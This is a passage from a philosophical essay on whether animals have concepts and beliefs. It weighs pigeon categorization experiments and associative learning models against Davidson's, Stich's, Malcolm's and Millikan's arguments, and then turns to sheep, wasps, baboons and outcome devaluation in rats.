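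This rules out pure rote memory, but not the exemplar account, since a bird that goes by resemblance would also confuse pictures of the same kind. Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber, biologists in Vienna, came closer to separating the two in a 2001 study. They trained four pigeons on 80 pictures, half of which contained people. Two got food for pecking at pictures with people, and the other two for pecking at pictures without them. Both pairs learned the task. On the scale that Herrnstein and colleagues used, they scored about .93 and .88 respectively on the training pictures, and about .73 and .75 on new colour pictures.

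Aust and Huber then cut pictures into squares and shuffled them at random. The birds could still sort familiar pictures cut into 256 squares. These squares were too small to contain a face, hand or leg, so the birds must have been recognising tiny details of particular pictures, probably specks of colour. They did much worse with shuffled versions of new pictures, whose details they had not memorised.

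In another test, Aust and Huber pasted people into scenes that had contained nobody during training. The two birds rewarded for pecking at people had learned not to peck at these scenes, and the background filled much more of the picture than the person did. If the birds went by overall resemblance to remembered pictures, they should have held back. Both pecked about as much as they did at ordinary pictures of people, even when the person was new to them and the background was familiar. The two birds rewarded for pecking at pictures without people responded at an in-between rate, as if the person and the background had opposite effects on them.

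This evidence is weak because each group had only two birds, and it conflicts with an earlier experiment. In 1983 Greene added a particular person to scenes that had not been rewarded, and her pigeons pecked according to the background. The safest conclusion is that a pigeon learns about particular pictures and about the category at the same time, and that training affects which of the two guides its pecking. We can explain all these results without assuming that the pigeons learned a rule, since a bird that had learned which shapes and colours are common in pictures of people could also have ignored the backgrounds.

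### An error-correcting learning rule

In *Error-Driven Learning in Visual Categorization and Object Recognition*, Soto and Wasserman built a common-elements model that avoids having to list what all trees share. The model treats each picture as a set of active elements drawn from a large pool. Each element has some probability of being active when a picture belongs to a given category, but it does not stand for a particular feature like greenness. An element may be active for most trees, for a few or for only one, and none has to be active for every tree.

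The model learns by a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning. After each picture, the link between each active element and the response changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of one element's link, and ΣV, the total for all the elements active in the picture, is the prediction of food. λ is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. The prediction error is λ − ΣV, and the learning rate, αβ, determines how much of that error the rule corrects in one step.

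Suppose element T is active for most trees, element S is active for most outdoor scenes with or without trees, and A, B and C are each active for a single picture. All links start at 0. Soto and Wasserman used learning rates of 0.002 when food came and 0.001 when it did not. The example below uses rates a hundred times larger, 0.2 and 0.1, to make the changes easy to see.

| Picture | Active elements | Prediction | Error | Change to each active link | T after | S after |
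|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, food | T, S, A | 0 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No tree, no food | S, B | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Tree, food | T, S, C | 0.38 | 0.62 | +0.124 | 0.324 | 0.304 |

After three pictures, the model already makes a higher prediction for a new outdoor scene if it contains a tree. A scene with a tree activates both T and S, so the prediction is 0.324 + 0.304 = 0.628. A scene without one activates only S, so the prediction is 0.304. With many more pictures, the value of T rises towards 1 and that of S falls back towards 0, because S keeps appearing without food.

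The link for A will not change again until the same picture returns, whereas T's link changes with almost every tree. This is why the model, like the pigeons with four keys, learns categories before individual pictures. It also explains why pigeons trained on more pictures per category learn more slowly but do better with new pictures.

A learning rule that fits old results could have been tailored to them, so Soto and Wasserman looked for a surprising prediction. They first trained pigeons on arbitrary groupings, which the birds had to learn picture by picture. They then dropped half of the pictures so that the remaining ones fell into two real categories. The birds already knew the answer for each of these pictures and made few errors. Under the rule, birds learn only from errors, so they should learn little about the categories, even though every picture they now saw fitted them.

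As predicted, these pigeons did worse on new pictures from the same categories than birds that had only had the category training. People who first memorised individual photographs showed the same effect. A bird looking for a rule that fit its pictures could have found one in the second stage, but earlier success seems to have kept the pigeons from learning it.

Soto and Wasserman acknowledge that the model also clearly fails in one case. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck the same key for people and for flowers. If it then learns something new about one category, it tends to apply what it learned to the other. People and flowers look very different, so shared visual elements can't explain this. The pigeon seems to have formed a common representation of everything that called for the same response. The model has no such representation, because it only links elements to responses.

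In other respects pigeons depend more on appearances than people do. Herrnstein and colleagues remarked that their birds' behaviour was easier to describe by what the pictures showed than by the pictures themselves. But a pigeon that has learned to recognise an object from a single view often does badly when the object is turned, and it needs practice with several views to improve. We would expect this if the bird were learning how things look and different trees happened to look much alike.

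### Comparing pigeons with machine learning

In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) explicitly compared pigeons with machines by fitting a small network to data from pigeons on four sorting tasks. The network has one layer between its input and output and only two adjustable parameters. It links regions of a space of possible stimuli to responses, generalizes what it learns to nearby stimuli, and uses prediction error to correct those links.

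The stimuli were patches of stripes, which varied in width and tilt. Some tasks depended on only one property. For example, wide stripes might call for one response and narrow stripes for the other. Other tasks required the bird to combine width and tilt. People learn the one-property tasks much faster, presumably because they look for a rule they can state. Pigeons learned both kinds of task equally fast, and so did the network.

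The pigeons' behavior after the experimenters changed the categories partway through is better evidence against a rule. The correct response stayed the same for some patches and reversed for others, and some patches came from a region the birds had never seen. The pigeons stayed accurate where the response was unchanged, but started near chance on the unfamiliar patches and well below chance where the response had reversed. They then improved gradually, whereas a bird that discovered the new one-property rule should have improved on all the patches together.

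Most people would fail to find a rule for the hardest tasks. In one of these, the two categories form one ring inside another when the width of the stripes is plotted against their tilt. The pigeons still learned this task. They were more accurate with new patches from inside the small ring and outside the large one than with patches from the rings themselves, but only about 60% correct with patches from the gap between the rings. The network reproduced this pattern too.

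Turner and Wasserman tested only one kind of associative model, and they acknowledge that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies under other conditions. Striped patches are also much simpler than photographs. Still, the experiments show that a very simple learner can match a pigeon in detail on tasks that seem to need some thought. In the University of Iowa's *In some ways a pigeon’s peck can mirror high tech*, Wasserman complains that people admire AI for learning much as a pigeon does but dismiss the same process in animals as "rigid and unsophisticated". He has a point about the power of the process, but comparing pigeons with AI can't tell us whether either has concepts in Davidson's sense, because that is just as disputed for the machines.

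### Same and different

*Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes a continuum from recognising a single stimulus, through sorting by category, to abstract concepts. Sameness is a standard example of an abstract concept because two things can be the same or different whatever they look like, whereas trees tend to look alike.

Psychologists often test for a concept of sameness with matching-to-sample. A pigeon sees a sample picture and then two more beside it, and gets food for pecking the one that matches the sample. In 1988 Anthony Wright and colleagues reported that pigeons trained on 152 pictures matched new pictures correctly about 80% of the time, as often as they matched the training pictures. Pigeons trained on only two pictures did no better than chance with new ones.

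The first group's success is hard to explain by visual similarity. In the tree experiment, an element like T reliably predicted food. In matching, a picture of a duck is correct when the sample is a duck but wrong when it is an apple, so the duck's features don't predict food by themselves. New pictures may also have very little in common with the old ones. To choose correctly between two new pictures, the bird has to respond to how each one relates to the sample.

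Accurate matching during training does not show that a bird has learned this relation. Wright demonstrated this in 1997 with cartoons of an apple, a duck and a bunch of grapes. These can form twelve displays, depending on which cartoon is the sample, which is the wrong choice and which side the match is on. Each pigeon trained on six of the twelve. If it had learned "when the sample is a duck, peck the duck", it should also have matched correctly on the other six, which used the same cartoons. Pigeons that had to peck the sample once or not at all before choosing failed on the untrained displays, so they had apparently learned each display as a whole pattern. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times did as well on the untrained displays and on new cartoons as they had in training, which suggests that they had learned the relation.

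Jeffrey Katz and Wright found a similar dependence on training in another task. Pigeons saw two pictures and had to peck the lower one if they were the same and a white rectangle if they were different. Birds trained with eight pictures failed with new ones. They improved as the experimenters expanded the training set, and by 256 pictures they did as well with new pictures as with old ones. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys reached that point by 128. Pigeons that trained for just as long with only the same eight pictures never learned to do the task with new ones. The birds' success depended little, if at all, on how closely the new pictures resembled the training ones, as rated by people.

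A rival explanation is that pigeons in such tasks respond to how varied the whole display is. In experiments by Michael Young and Edward Wasserman, pigeons learned to give one response to 16 identical icons and another to 16 different ones. When they saw mixtures, their "different" responses became rarer as the number of different icons fell. A standard measure of variety, called entropy, captures this:

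H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of the display that each kind of icon makes up. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and 16 different ones have an entropy of 4. Two different icons have an entropy of 1, which is much closer to 0 than to 4. If the birds were responding to entropy, they should have had trouble with displays of just two icons. They did, either performing at chance or responding "same".

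This explanation works well for large displays but less well for the others. In Katz and Wright's task, two different pictures always have an entropy of 1 and two identical ones an entropy of 0, whatever the pictures show. A bird that had learned to respond to entropy should therefore have transferred after training on eight pictures, and none did. The birds trained on larger sets might still have learned to detect any variety at all, but with only two pictures that is hard to distinguish from noticing that they differ. In matching-to-sample, overall variety doesn't help the bird, because every display contains two matching pictures and a different one. The display's entropy is about 0.92 whichever side the match is on, so the bird has to compare particular pictures.

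Honeybees that had learned to match colours could then match smells. Shared appearance is an even less plausible explanation here, since a colour and a smell have no visible features in common. The bees also show that an animal with a brain far smaller than a pigeon's can respond to sameness.

### Sorting trees and taking something to be a tree

These experiments show that pigeons don't react only to the particular pictures they trained on. Their categories also overlap with ours, and they make some of the same mistakes. Pigeons can learn to give different responses to individual pictures within a category, so they don't extend a response to new pictures just because they can't tell the pictures apart. This meets one of Wasserman's conditions for having a concept.

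By Davidson's standard, though, a bird that pecks at 400 new pictures of trees has only responded in the same way to 400 more pictures. The same is true of harder categories. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, every pigeon learned to sort ultrasound videos of hearts into two categories, but nobody would infer that the birds took anything to be a heart. Their accuracy is consistent with their taking the videos to be of some other kind, or of no kind at all.

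The errors that drive the error-correcting rule are about food, so the rule does not seem to supply what Davidson thought animals lacked. When a pigeon pecks at a picture and gets no food, the rule weakens the links that led to the peck, whether the picture shows celery or an oak. Unrewarded pecks at trees could happen in the 1976 experiment, where some tree pictures came and went without any food. The rule has no separate quantity for having taken celery to be a tree. On Dretske's account, the bird may still misrepresent the celery, but because of its training history rather than the missing food.

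A simple rule predicts the pigeons' pecking. This removes a reason for attributing judgement to them, since sorting does not seem to require it, but it gives no independent reason to deny that they judge. The same rule predicted how people would do after memorising photographs, and people can certainly judge that a picture shows a car. A process of this kind may therefore operate in a creature that also has beliefs.

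The result that the model could not explain may matter more here than any score for new pictures. Davidson thought that a concept must be connected to others, and in most of these experiments the bird learned only to peck at a tree. But when a pigeon learns a new response to people and applies it to flowers from the same group, the grouping has an effect that nobody trained. This is still very far from believing that snakes have no feet, and the connection is between responses, so Davidson would probably not have counted it. It is nevertheless a small example of the kind of evidence he asked for, which accurate sorting alone could not provide.

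## The dog that knows its owner

People say what dogs believe far more often than they say what a pigeon believes about a photograph. When a dog hears a key in the front door and runs into the hall wagging its tail, someone is likely to say that it knows its owner is home. Davidson agreed that such remarks help us explain what dogs do, but he did not think they describe anything a dog believes. Two of his arguments start from everyday cases like this one, the first about how finely we distinguish beliefs and the second about how much else a believer has to believe.

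### The owner who is also a bank president

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson imagined that the dog's owner is Mr Smith, the president of a bank. If the dog knows that its owner is home, does it also know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle or make sense of these questions.

It is easier to say what a person believes than what a dog believes. Suppose Mr Smith's neighbour sees him come home but has no idea where he works. She believes that the man next door is home, but not that a bank president is home, even though the man next door is one. Philosophers say that such a belief has intensional content, which means that its content depends on how the believer thinks of a thing. Swapping two descriptions of that thing can therefore turn a true report of the belief into a false one. The same swap can't make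 a true report of where Mr Smith is standing false. If the man next door is in the hall, then a bank president is in the hall, whatever anyone thinks.

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson used this to test whether a report attributes a propositional attitude, and applied it to a story of Malcolm's. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs straight at an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm held that anyone watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right. Davidson added that the oak was the oldest tree in view. He asked whether the dog therefore thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in view, or that it went up the same tree as in the last chase.

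A person could believe that the cat went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, so these are different beliefs. But if nothing about the dog could make one report true and the other false, then we do not identify a particular belief when we say what the dog "thinks". Davidson concluded that we may not be attributing a belief to the dog at all. The neighbour can settle such questions by telling us who she takes the man to be, but the dog has no way to do this.

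Davidson's examples make the problem look worse than it is. A dog has no dealings with banks and, as far as anyone knows, no interest in the ages of trees. It seems reasonable to answer that it does not think of its owner as a bank president, rather than that the question makes no sense. The hard cases are ways of thinking that a dog might have. Suppose Mr Smith comes home in a motorcycle helmet. The dog growls at him until he speaks, and then brings him its ball. It has treated the same man first as a stranger and then as its owner, which is at least similar to the neighbour's case. Davidson could reply that a helmet and a voice are different stimuli, and that any creature capable of discrimination may react differently to them. That explains the growling well enough, but it explains the ball less well, because the dog brings it to a man who is still wearing the helmet.

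Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects to the form of the argument, which seems to be that propositional attitudes require language because both have a certain property, such as intensional content. This is a fallacy, just as it would be to argue that milk requires paint because both are white, unless only language has the property. Roskies finds no argument for that in Davidson. Roskies also doubts that all our beliefs have definite content. Even if thought had to be in a language, the language might be internal. Fodor held that creatures think in a "language of thought", which they need not be able to speak.

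The charge succeeds against anyone who offers the argument as a proof. But Davidson wrote in the same essay that these considerations do not demonstrate that thought needs language, and suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without it. The remaining challenge is to find something in a dog's behaviour that marks the distinctions we make by talking.

### Reports that leave the dog's way of thinking open

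The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that the challenge rested on a misunderstanding of what we say about dogs. In 1973 he proposed that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we are only picking out the man and the door, not claiming to know how the dog thinks of them. Philosophers call such a report *de re*, meaning that it is about the thing itself. A *de dicto* report is also meant to capture how the believer thinks of the thing. If the dog's master is the bank president, we can replace "its master" with "the bank president" in a *de re* report without making it false.

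Armstrong still supposed that the dog had its own way of thinking. On his account, the dog has one concept that refers to the same man as our words "the dog's master", another that refers to the same door as "the door", and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as "at". He thought that animal psychologists might need generations of work to find out exactly what these concepts are.

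Davidson answered that we can make a *de re* report without knowing the believer's description of the object, but that the report still implies there is one. He is right that the dog must be able to pick out the tree somehow, but this is not obviously the same as having a description of it. A dog may be able to single out its owner by voice or smell alone, just as a person may recognise a tune without being able to say anything about it.

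The American philosopher Stephen Stich raised two objections of his own in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). The first was that Armstrong needs to swap predicates as well as names. If the dog's concept of being *at* a place only covers about the same cases as ours, then our reports of its beliefs must also allow us to replace one predicate with another that is true of the same things. No ordinary English report of a belief allows this. Jones may believe that the department chairman is going to audit his class. Even if the people who are going to audit it happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity, it does not follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. Stich considered this objection superficial, because Armstrong could invent a new verb, "believes\*", that permits the swap. His other objection was to the idea that psychologists could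 eventually tell us what the dog thinks.

### What a dog would have to know about bones and trees

Stich's dog, Fido, sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and starts pawing at the spot. We would naturally say that Fido believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard. But Fido presumably has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body, and he would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. Realistic plastic covered in flavoured soy protein might fool him, and we could not explain to him how it differs from a bone. Stich argued that we would not credit a person this ignorant with the concept of a bone, so we should not credit Fido with it. The same goes for the concepts of meat, yards and burying, which leaves us without words to say what Fido does believe.

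Suppose that research produced a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone. We could predict his behaviour perfectly, but we still could not say what he believes. Saying that he believes there is a bone in front of him credits him with too much knowledge of bones. Replacing "a bone" with "an object with such-and-such a surface chemistry" credits him with a knowledge of chemistry that he even more obviously lacks.

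Davidson's holism creates the same difficulty for Malcolm's dog. Davidson argued that the dog could not believe a particular object is a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. As with the black snake, he gave no fixed list of required beliefs. The dog would also need beliefs about cats, such as that they can climb and that the one it was just chasing is still nearby.

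Davidson also used holism against *de re* reports. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that unless Fido had many related beliefs, we could not even say that Fido's belief is about a cat rather than the cat's surface or a stage in its history.

A dog's behaviour could be evidence for some of the beliefs on Davidson's list. If it waits under the oak, and gives up sooner when it has seen the cat run off, that is some evidence that it expects the cat to be nearby. Its choices could show that it treats trees as places where cats go and dogs can't follow. It is much harder to imagine what behaviour would show that it believes trees need water. Davidson thought that wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs we have no idea how to test for, and that this makes the first attribution seem doubtful. How doubtful it seems depends on which missing beliefs matter. A small child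 may know nothing about what trees need and still think that the cat is up one, and Davidson's refusal to give a fixed list seems to allow this.

Stich agreed with Davidson that we can only say what someone believes against a large background of other beliefs, but disagreed about why. Davidson required that most of the background be true, while Stich required that we share it. On Stich's view, someone who lacks most of our beliefs about bones is as hard to describe as someone whose beliefs about them are mostly false, because the difficulty comes from how far the believer's beliefs are from those of whoever is describing them.

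This led Stich to argue that an animal could have beliefs even if we cannot say what their content is. Scientists in the distant future may hold theories so unlike ours that we could not now express any of them, but it would be perverse to conclude that they will have no beliefs. There is also a strong case that Fido has states that do what beliefs do. Suppose a man who saw his wife put beer in the refrigerator eats some salty crisps, wants a beer and goes to the refrigerator. We can hardly explain this without mentioning what he wants and believes. With a few changes for what dogs like, the same explanation fits a dog's behaviour, and Stich thought it would be remarkable if it were right for people and wrong for animals so closely related to them.

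In our ordinary notion, therefore, a belief combines with desires and perceptions to produce action, and we can state its content in a that-clause. These features normally occur together, but Fido seems to have states with only the first. If we call those states beliefs, Stich argued, some beliefs are neither true nor false, and it becomes hard to say what reasoning well with them would be. If we don't, whether a state counts as a belief depends on how closely its owner resembles us, which is no basis for a science of behaviour. Stich quoted his young son's answer, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," and concluded that the ordinary notion does not settle whether animals have beliefs.

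Some philosophers have been more hopeful about finding words for Fido's beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, and by José Bermúdez, to study what an animal discriminates under various conditions and then stipulate what our terms mean when we apply them to that animal. We might say that Fido believes there is a "chewbone" in the yard, and explain that the word covers whatever he treats as a bone and implies nothing about anatomy. Stich's argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that we cannot include the list of chemicals in what Fido believes, and a reader who understands "chewbone" does not have to include it.

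Bermúdez also proposed that such beliefs are true when they lead a creature to act in ways that satisfy its desires. When Fido wants something to gnaw, his belief is true if it leads him to the right spot and false if it leads him to an empty flower bed. This would let us call a dog's beliefs true or false, which Stich thought we could not do if we cannot say what the dog believes. But it requires us to know what Fido wants, and Davidson held that nothing can have desires without beliefs, so an opponent could demand evidence for both at once.

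### Malcolm's distinction and simpler thoughts

Malcolm explains why it can be right to say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak by distinguishing between thinking that something is so and *having the thought that* it is so. Österman, in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, explains that only having the thought implies framing a proposition. Malcolm complained that philosophers who deny that animals think equate thoughts with their expression in language.

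On Österman's reading, Malcolm was not crediting the dog with a simpler kind of inner state that causes it to bark. Malcolm thought that if we say a cat watching a mouse hole believes a mouse may come out, we only place what the cat does in the larger pattern of cats hunting mice. Similarly, if we say a baby reaching for a bottle believes there is milk in it, we mean that the baby reaches for a bottle like the one that has fed it before, and perhaps that it will reject the bottle if it tastes chalk water. For Malcolm, the belief is just this behaviour in these circumstances.

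This answers the question about the oldest tree in sight quite well. If "the dog thinks the cat went up the oak" describes a piece of cat-chasing, there is no hidden content that could match one phrase and not another. But Malcolm's answer gives up the kind of explanation Stich found so natural, in which the belief helps to cause the behaviour. His account also makes it harder to say what the dog has got wrong. Dogs that chase cats usually end up nearer to the cat, but this one is barking at a tree with no cat in it. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast also departs from its usual pattern. Malcolm needs the dog's mistake to be more than such a departure, and the obvious difference is that the dog is trying to reach the cat.

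Davidson took Malcolm's distinction to be close to his own distinction between having a belief and having the concept of belief, but he denied that the dog has even beliefs. He held that nothing can think without the concept of a thought. That claim is a separate argument against animal belief, and the examples of the bank president and the oak tree do not support it.

The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock defended a position between Davidson's and the view that animals think much as we do. In a 2000 paper, *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts*, he argued that animals can have simple thoughts, and that Davidson's points about intensional content and holism limit what these thoughts can be without ruling them out. One thought beyond that limit is the belief that there is a largest prime number, which Davidson said it would be absurd to try to detect in someone without asking. Nothing a dog does could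 express such a belief, but a dog that rears up against an oak and barks into it does seem to express something about where the cat is.

If Glock is right, we should choose the less specific of two reports when behaviour can't decide between them. "The dog thinks the cat is up there" commits us to much less than "the dog thinks the cat is up the oak". Davidson would still ask what makes even the vaguer report a report of a thought. But his two arguments were about how specific our reports are, so they have less force against someone who has given up that specificity.

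### Did Davidson deny that animals think?

Couto (2022) argues that most readers have misread these arguments as attempts to show that creatures without language do not think. On Couto's reading, Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that they do, because countless sets of beliefs would explain a dog's behaviour equally well and only speech could help us choose among them. Saying that a dog believes its owner is home is justified in practice because it helps us predict what the dog will do, but it leaves open whether the dog literally believes anything.

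Several passages fit this reading. In 1975 Davidson admitted that his considerations were not an argument and would persuade dog lovers less than others. In a 1987 essay he discussed monkeys that cry out at danger, and said in brackets that he was not arguing that they have no intentions or beliefs. He also admitted in *Rational Animals* that he did not know how to prove one step that his case for language required.

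But the same essay contains statements that are very hard to read as mere doubt. Davidson stated his thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language". He wrote that we can keep explaining the behaviour of speechless creatures by attributing beliefs to them while recognising that they do not have any. He compared this to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and supposes that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. He wrote that this observer might be justified but would be wrong.

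Couto also uses two other passages selectively. Couto quotes Davidson's remark that there probably can't be much thought without language as if it were all he had to say on the subject. In the essay, that remark sums up only the points about intensional content and holism, and Davidson then turns to the argument he relied on most. Couto also cites a footnote in which Davidson says that only men and women have anything enough like a language to *justify* attributing thoughts to them, but in the preceding sentence Davidson says that he was arguing "that only creatures with a language can think".

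Couto seems to be right about what the examples of the bank president and the oak tree can establish, but wrong about what Davidson believed. Davidson was unsure that he had proved his thesis, which is different from being unsure of the thesis. Couto also says that Davidson sides with Stich, but Stich thought that the question of whether dogs have beliefs would have no answer even given all the facts about dogs, not that dogs have beliefs we can never confirm.

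The sceptical view is hard to limit to animals. Someone who pulls on both ends of a piece of string may want to break it or to see which hand is stronger. Asking them helps, but Davidson held that some indeterminacy remains however much a person says. Couto admits that this may make human thoughts impossible to confirm too. Couto answers that language lets us judge whether a creature acts for reasons, but concedes that some readers will find this unconvincing.

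Roskies argues that sensible, predictable behaviour could be evidence of belief in the way that a rash is evidence of Lyme disease. The rash is good evidence even though people can have either one without the other. The missile example shows that such evidence can mislead, because we know who built the missile and what they wanted. We know nothing comparable about dogs.

### Familiar looks and particular individuals

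Armstrong's reports assume that the dog can pick out its owner. A dog that ran to greet a certain look, voice and smell might seem to do this without keeping track of any particular man. Similarly, the pigeons that learned to peck at pictures of one woman may have been responding to a certain look without keeping track of her.

The difference between reacting to Mr Smith's appearance and keeping track of Mr Smith himself shows when another man looks like him or his own appearance changes. Suppose he has an identical twin who also smells like him. A creature that greets the twin has mistaken one man for another if it keeps track of Mr Smith, but has made no mistake if it only reacts to his appearance. Or suppose Mr Smith hides a ball in the shed while wearing his helmet, and the dog later pesters him for it when he is bareheaded. The dog has used something it learned about him under one appearance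 when he has another, which a creature that only reacts to appearances would have no reason to do.

*Sheep recognize familiar and unfamiliar human faces from two-dimensional images* (Knolle, Goncalves and Morton, 2017) reports an experiment on whether sheep memorise images or recognise individuals. Eight sheep walked round a one-way circuit to a pair of screens and got food for approaching a photograph of one of four celebrities, including Barack Obama and Emma Watson. The other screen was blank at first, then showed an object, and finally showed a stranger of the same sex and ethnicity. Against strangers, the sheep improved from 71.5% correct to 79.3% over four sessions, where chance was 50%. With new photographs showing the celebrities' faces at an angle, the sheep were correct 66.5% of the time.

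The experimenters also included a photograph of a woman who had handled the sheep for at least two hours a day. The sheep had never seen a picture of her before, but they chose it over a stranger's face 71.8% of the time. An earlier experiment that Knolle and colleagues describe also suggests that sheep connect photographs with people they have met. Those sheep needed about 28 trials to learn to tell two familiar human faces apart, and about 75 for two unfamiliar ones.

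Memory for images does not easily explain how the sheep picked out their handler's photograph, but they could have done so without knowing who she was. Training had rewarded them for choosing a face they had seen before over one they had not, so they only had to find her face more familiar than the other. Each sheep also saw her photograph only three times. The sheep could have picked out the celebrities by hairstyle, because the strangers in the final test did not have matching hairstyles and a hairstyle may still be recognisable when the head turns.

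Other researchers mostly disputed a different claim, that sheep recognise faces about as well as people do. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (*Are face recognition abilities in humans and sheep really ‘comparable’?*, 2019) found the claim unwarranted but accepted that the sheep had shown advanced abilities. Kendrick (*Response to ‘Sheep recognize familiar and unfamiliar human faces from two-dimensional images’*, 2019) agreed that eight sheep and a few faces could support only preliminary conclusions, but pointed to more than thirty years of other evidence that sheep are expert at recognising faces. Peirce (*Do sheep really recognize faces?*, 2019) also thought studies from Kendrick's laboratory in the 1990s made a stronger case, because they used more faces and a wider range of conditions.

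An experiment on paper wasps tested how nestmates treat a familiar individual whose appearance has changed. Wasps of the species *Polistes fuscatus* have yellow markings on the face and abdomen that vary widely, and the members of a nest form a dominance hierarchy. In 2002 the biologist Elizabeth Tibbetts reported painting some wasps to change their markings and painting others without changing their markings. Nestmates were more aggressive toward the wasps with new markings than toward the others, and this aggression declined as the new markings became familiar.

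The wasps were evidently using the markings to tell nestmates apart. But the extra aggression suggests that changing the markings made a nestmate seem like a different wasp, at least for a while. The aggression later declined, perhaps because the others worked out that this was the same wasp with a repainted face, or perhaps because they got used to a newcomer. It would help to know whether a repainted wasp gets its old rank back or has to fight for a new one.

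Baboons provide better evidence that animals keep information about particular individuals. Female baboons inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families rank above or below one another. In a 2003 study of wild baboons in Botswana, Thore Bergman and colleagues played females recordings of one female making threatening grunts and another screaming. Each listener heard three kinds of sequence: one that fitted the existing ranks, one suggesting that a female had overpowered a higher-ranking member of her own family, and one suggesting that she had overpowered a female from a higher-ranking family. The listeners responded most strongly to an apparent reversal between families.

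Each grunt or scream was an ordinary sound from a familiar animal, so the surprise came from the combination. To be surprised, a listener had to connect the voices with what she had learned about the callers. She could have done some of this by remembering which female in each pair usually screams. A group of 20 females has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. But such a record would make both kinds of reversal surprising, and would not by itself explain why a reversal between families surprised listeners more. Bergman and colleagues concluded that baboons classify each other by rank and by family at the same time.

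### Millikan on keeping track of things

Ruth Millikan's account of concepts readily credits animals like these with concepts. *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) argues that to have a concept of an individual is to be able to re-identify it under different conditions, in order to gather information about it on one occasion and use it on another. The book extends the account to kinds of animal and to stuffs such as milk. On this account, a concept is not a description, and two thinkers can have a concept of the same thing while recognising it in entirely different ways.

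On this account, the dog has a concept of Mr Smith if it can recognise him by sight, smell and voice, and uses what it learns about him through one sense when it meets him through another. Since Mr Smith is a bank president, the dog would then have a concept of a man who is a bank president, without having the concept of a bank. The account also greatly weakens Davidson's appeal to a list of beliefs about trees, because a dog does not need to believe that trees burn in order to recognise them again and remember that cats escape up them. Stich's problem of putting the dog's way of thinking into words remains, but it is no longer a reason to doubt that the dog is thinking about a particular thing.

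One objection to Millikan's account is that it attributes concepts too widely. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face can still unlock when she puts on glasses, and it then applies the settings it has stored for her. It re-identifies one person through some changes and uses information it gathered earlier. If that is enough for a concept, phones have concepts of their owners, and Davidson's complaint about the earthworm and the sunflower seems to apply again.

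Millikan could reply that the phone's information serves only a few purposes that its designers chose, whereas an animal can learn many things about an individual and use them in ways that nobody arranged. A baboon may need to know who is calling to decide whom to avoid, whom to support in a fight or whether to look round. This difference is real but one of degree, and Millikan does not say in her definition how varied the uses must be. The paper wasps would probably qualify too, if they remember how they have fared against particular nestmates. Someone who shares Davidson's standards will find that hard to accept, but someone who thinks concepts can be simple as well as rich may welcome it.

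The account does supply a kind of error that does not depend on our choice of categories. A dog that treats Mr Smith and his twin as one man has mixed up information about two people, and may go to the wrong twin for its ball. Millikan thought that people can discover such confusions because their judgements start to contradict each other. Someone who concludes both that Mr Smith is in the kitchen and that he is not has reason to suspect there are two men. The dog will be disappointed when the twin has no ball, but to discover its mistake in this way it would also need the ability to judge that something is *not* so, which none of these recognition experiments tested for.

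## Rats that stop working for spoiled food

A dog that pesters its owner for a ball may know that the owner has it, or may just have a habit of pestering. Davidson held that an animal can learn how to act without learning that anything is the case, so he could always attribute the pestering to habit. For one kind of trained action, psychologists have found a way to tell knowledge from habit. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food disgusting to the rat while the lever is out of reach, and then see whether the rat still presses the lever.

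### Spoiling the reward

Many psychologists once thought that a trained rat learns nothing about the food it works for. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, connects this idea with Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect". On this view, a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and a response, such as pressing it. The rat would therefore know how to press the lever without knowing that pressing brings food.

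Outcome devaluation tests this by making a reward unattractive after training and checking whether the animal performs the trained action less often, even before the action is next rewarded. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then remove the lever, let the rat eat free pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After a few rounds of this, the rat refuses the pellets. Finally, the experimenters put back the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and count the presses.

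Experimenters leave food out of the test because a rat with only a stimulus-response link would also stop pressing if each press produced something disgusting. Without food, the rat can't learn to stop this way during the test, and it couldn't have learned to while it was getting sick because there was no lever to press. The link should therefore be as strong in this rat as in one that still likes the pellets. Both will press less as the lever keeps yielding nothing, but the link alone gives no reason to expect a difference between them. If the rat that now dislikes the pellets presses less than the other, it must have learned something that connects pressing with pellets.

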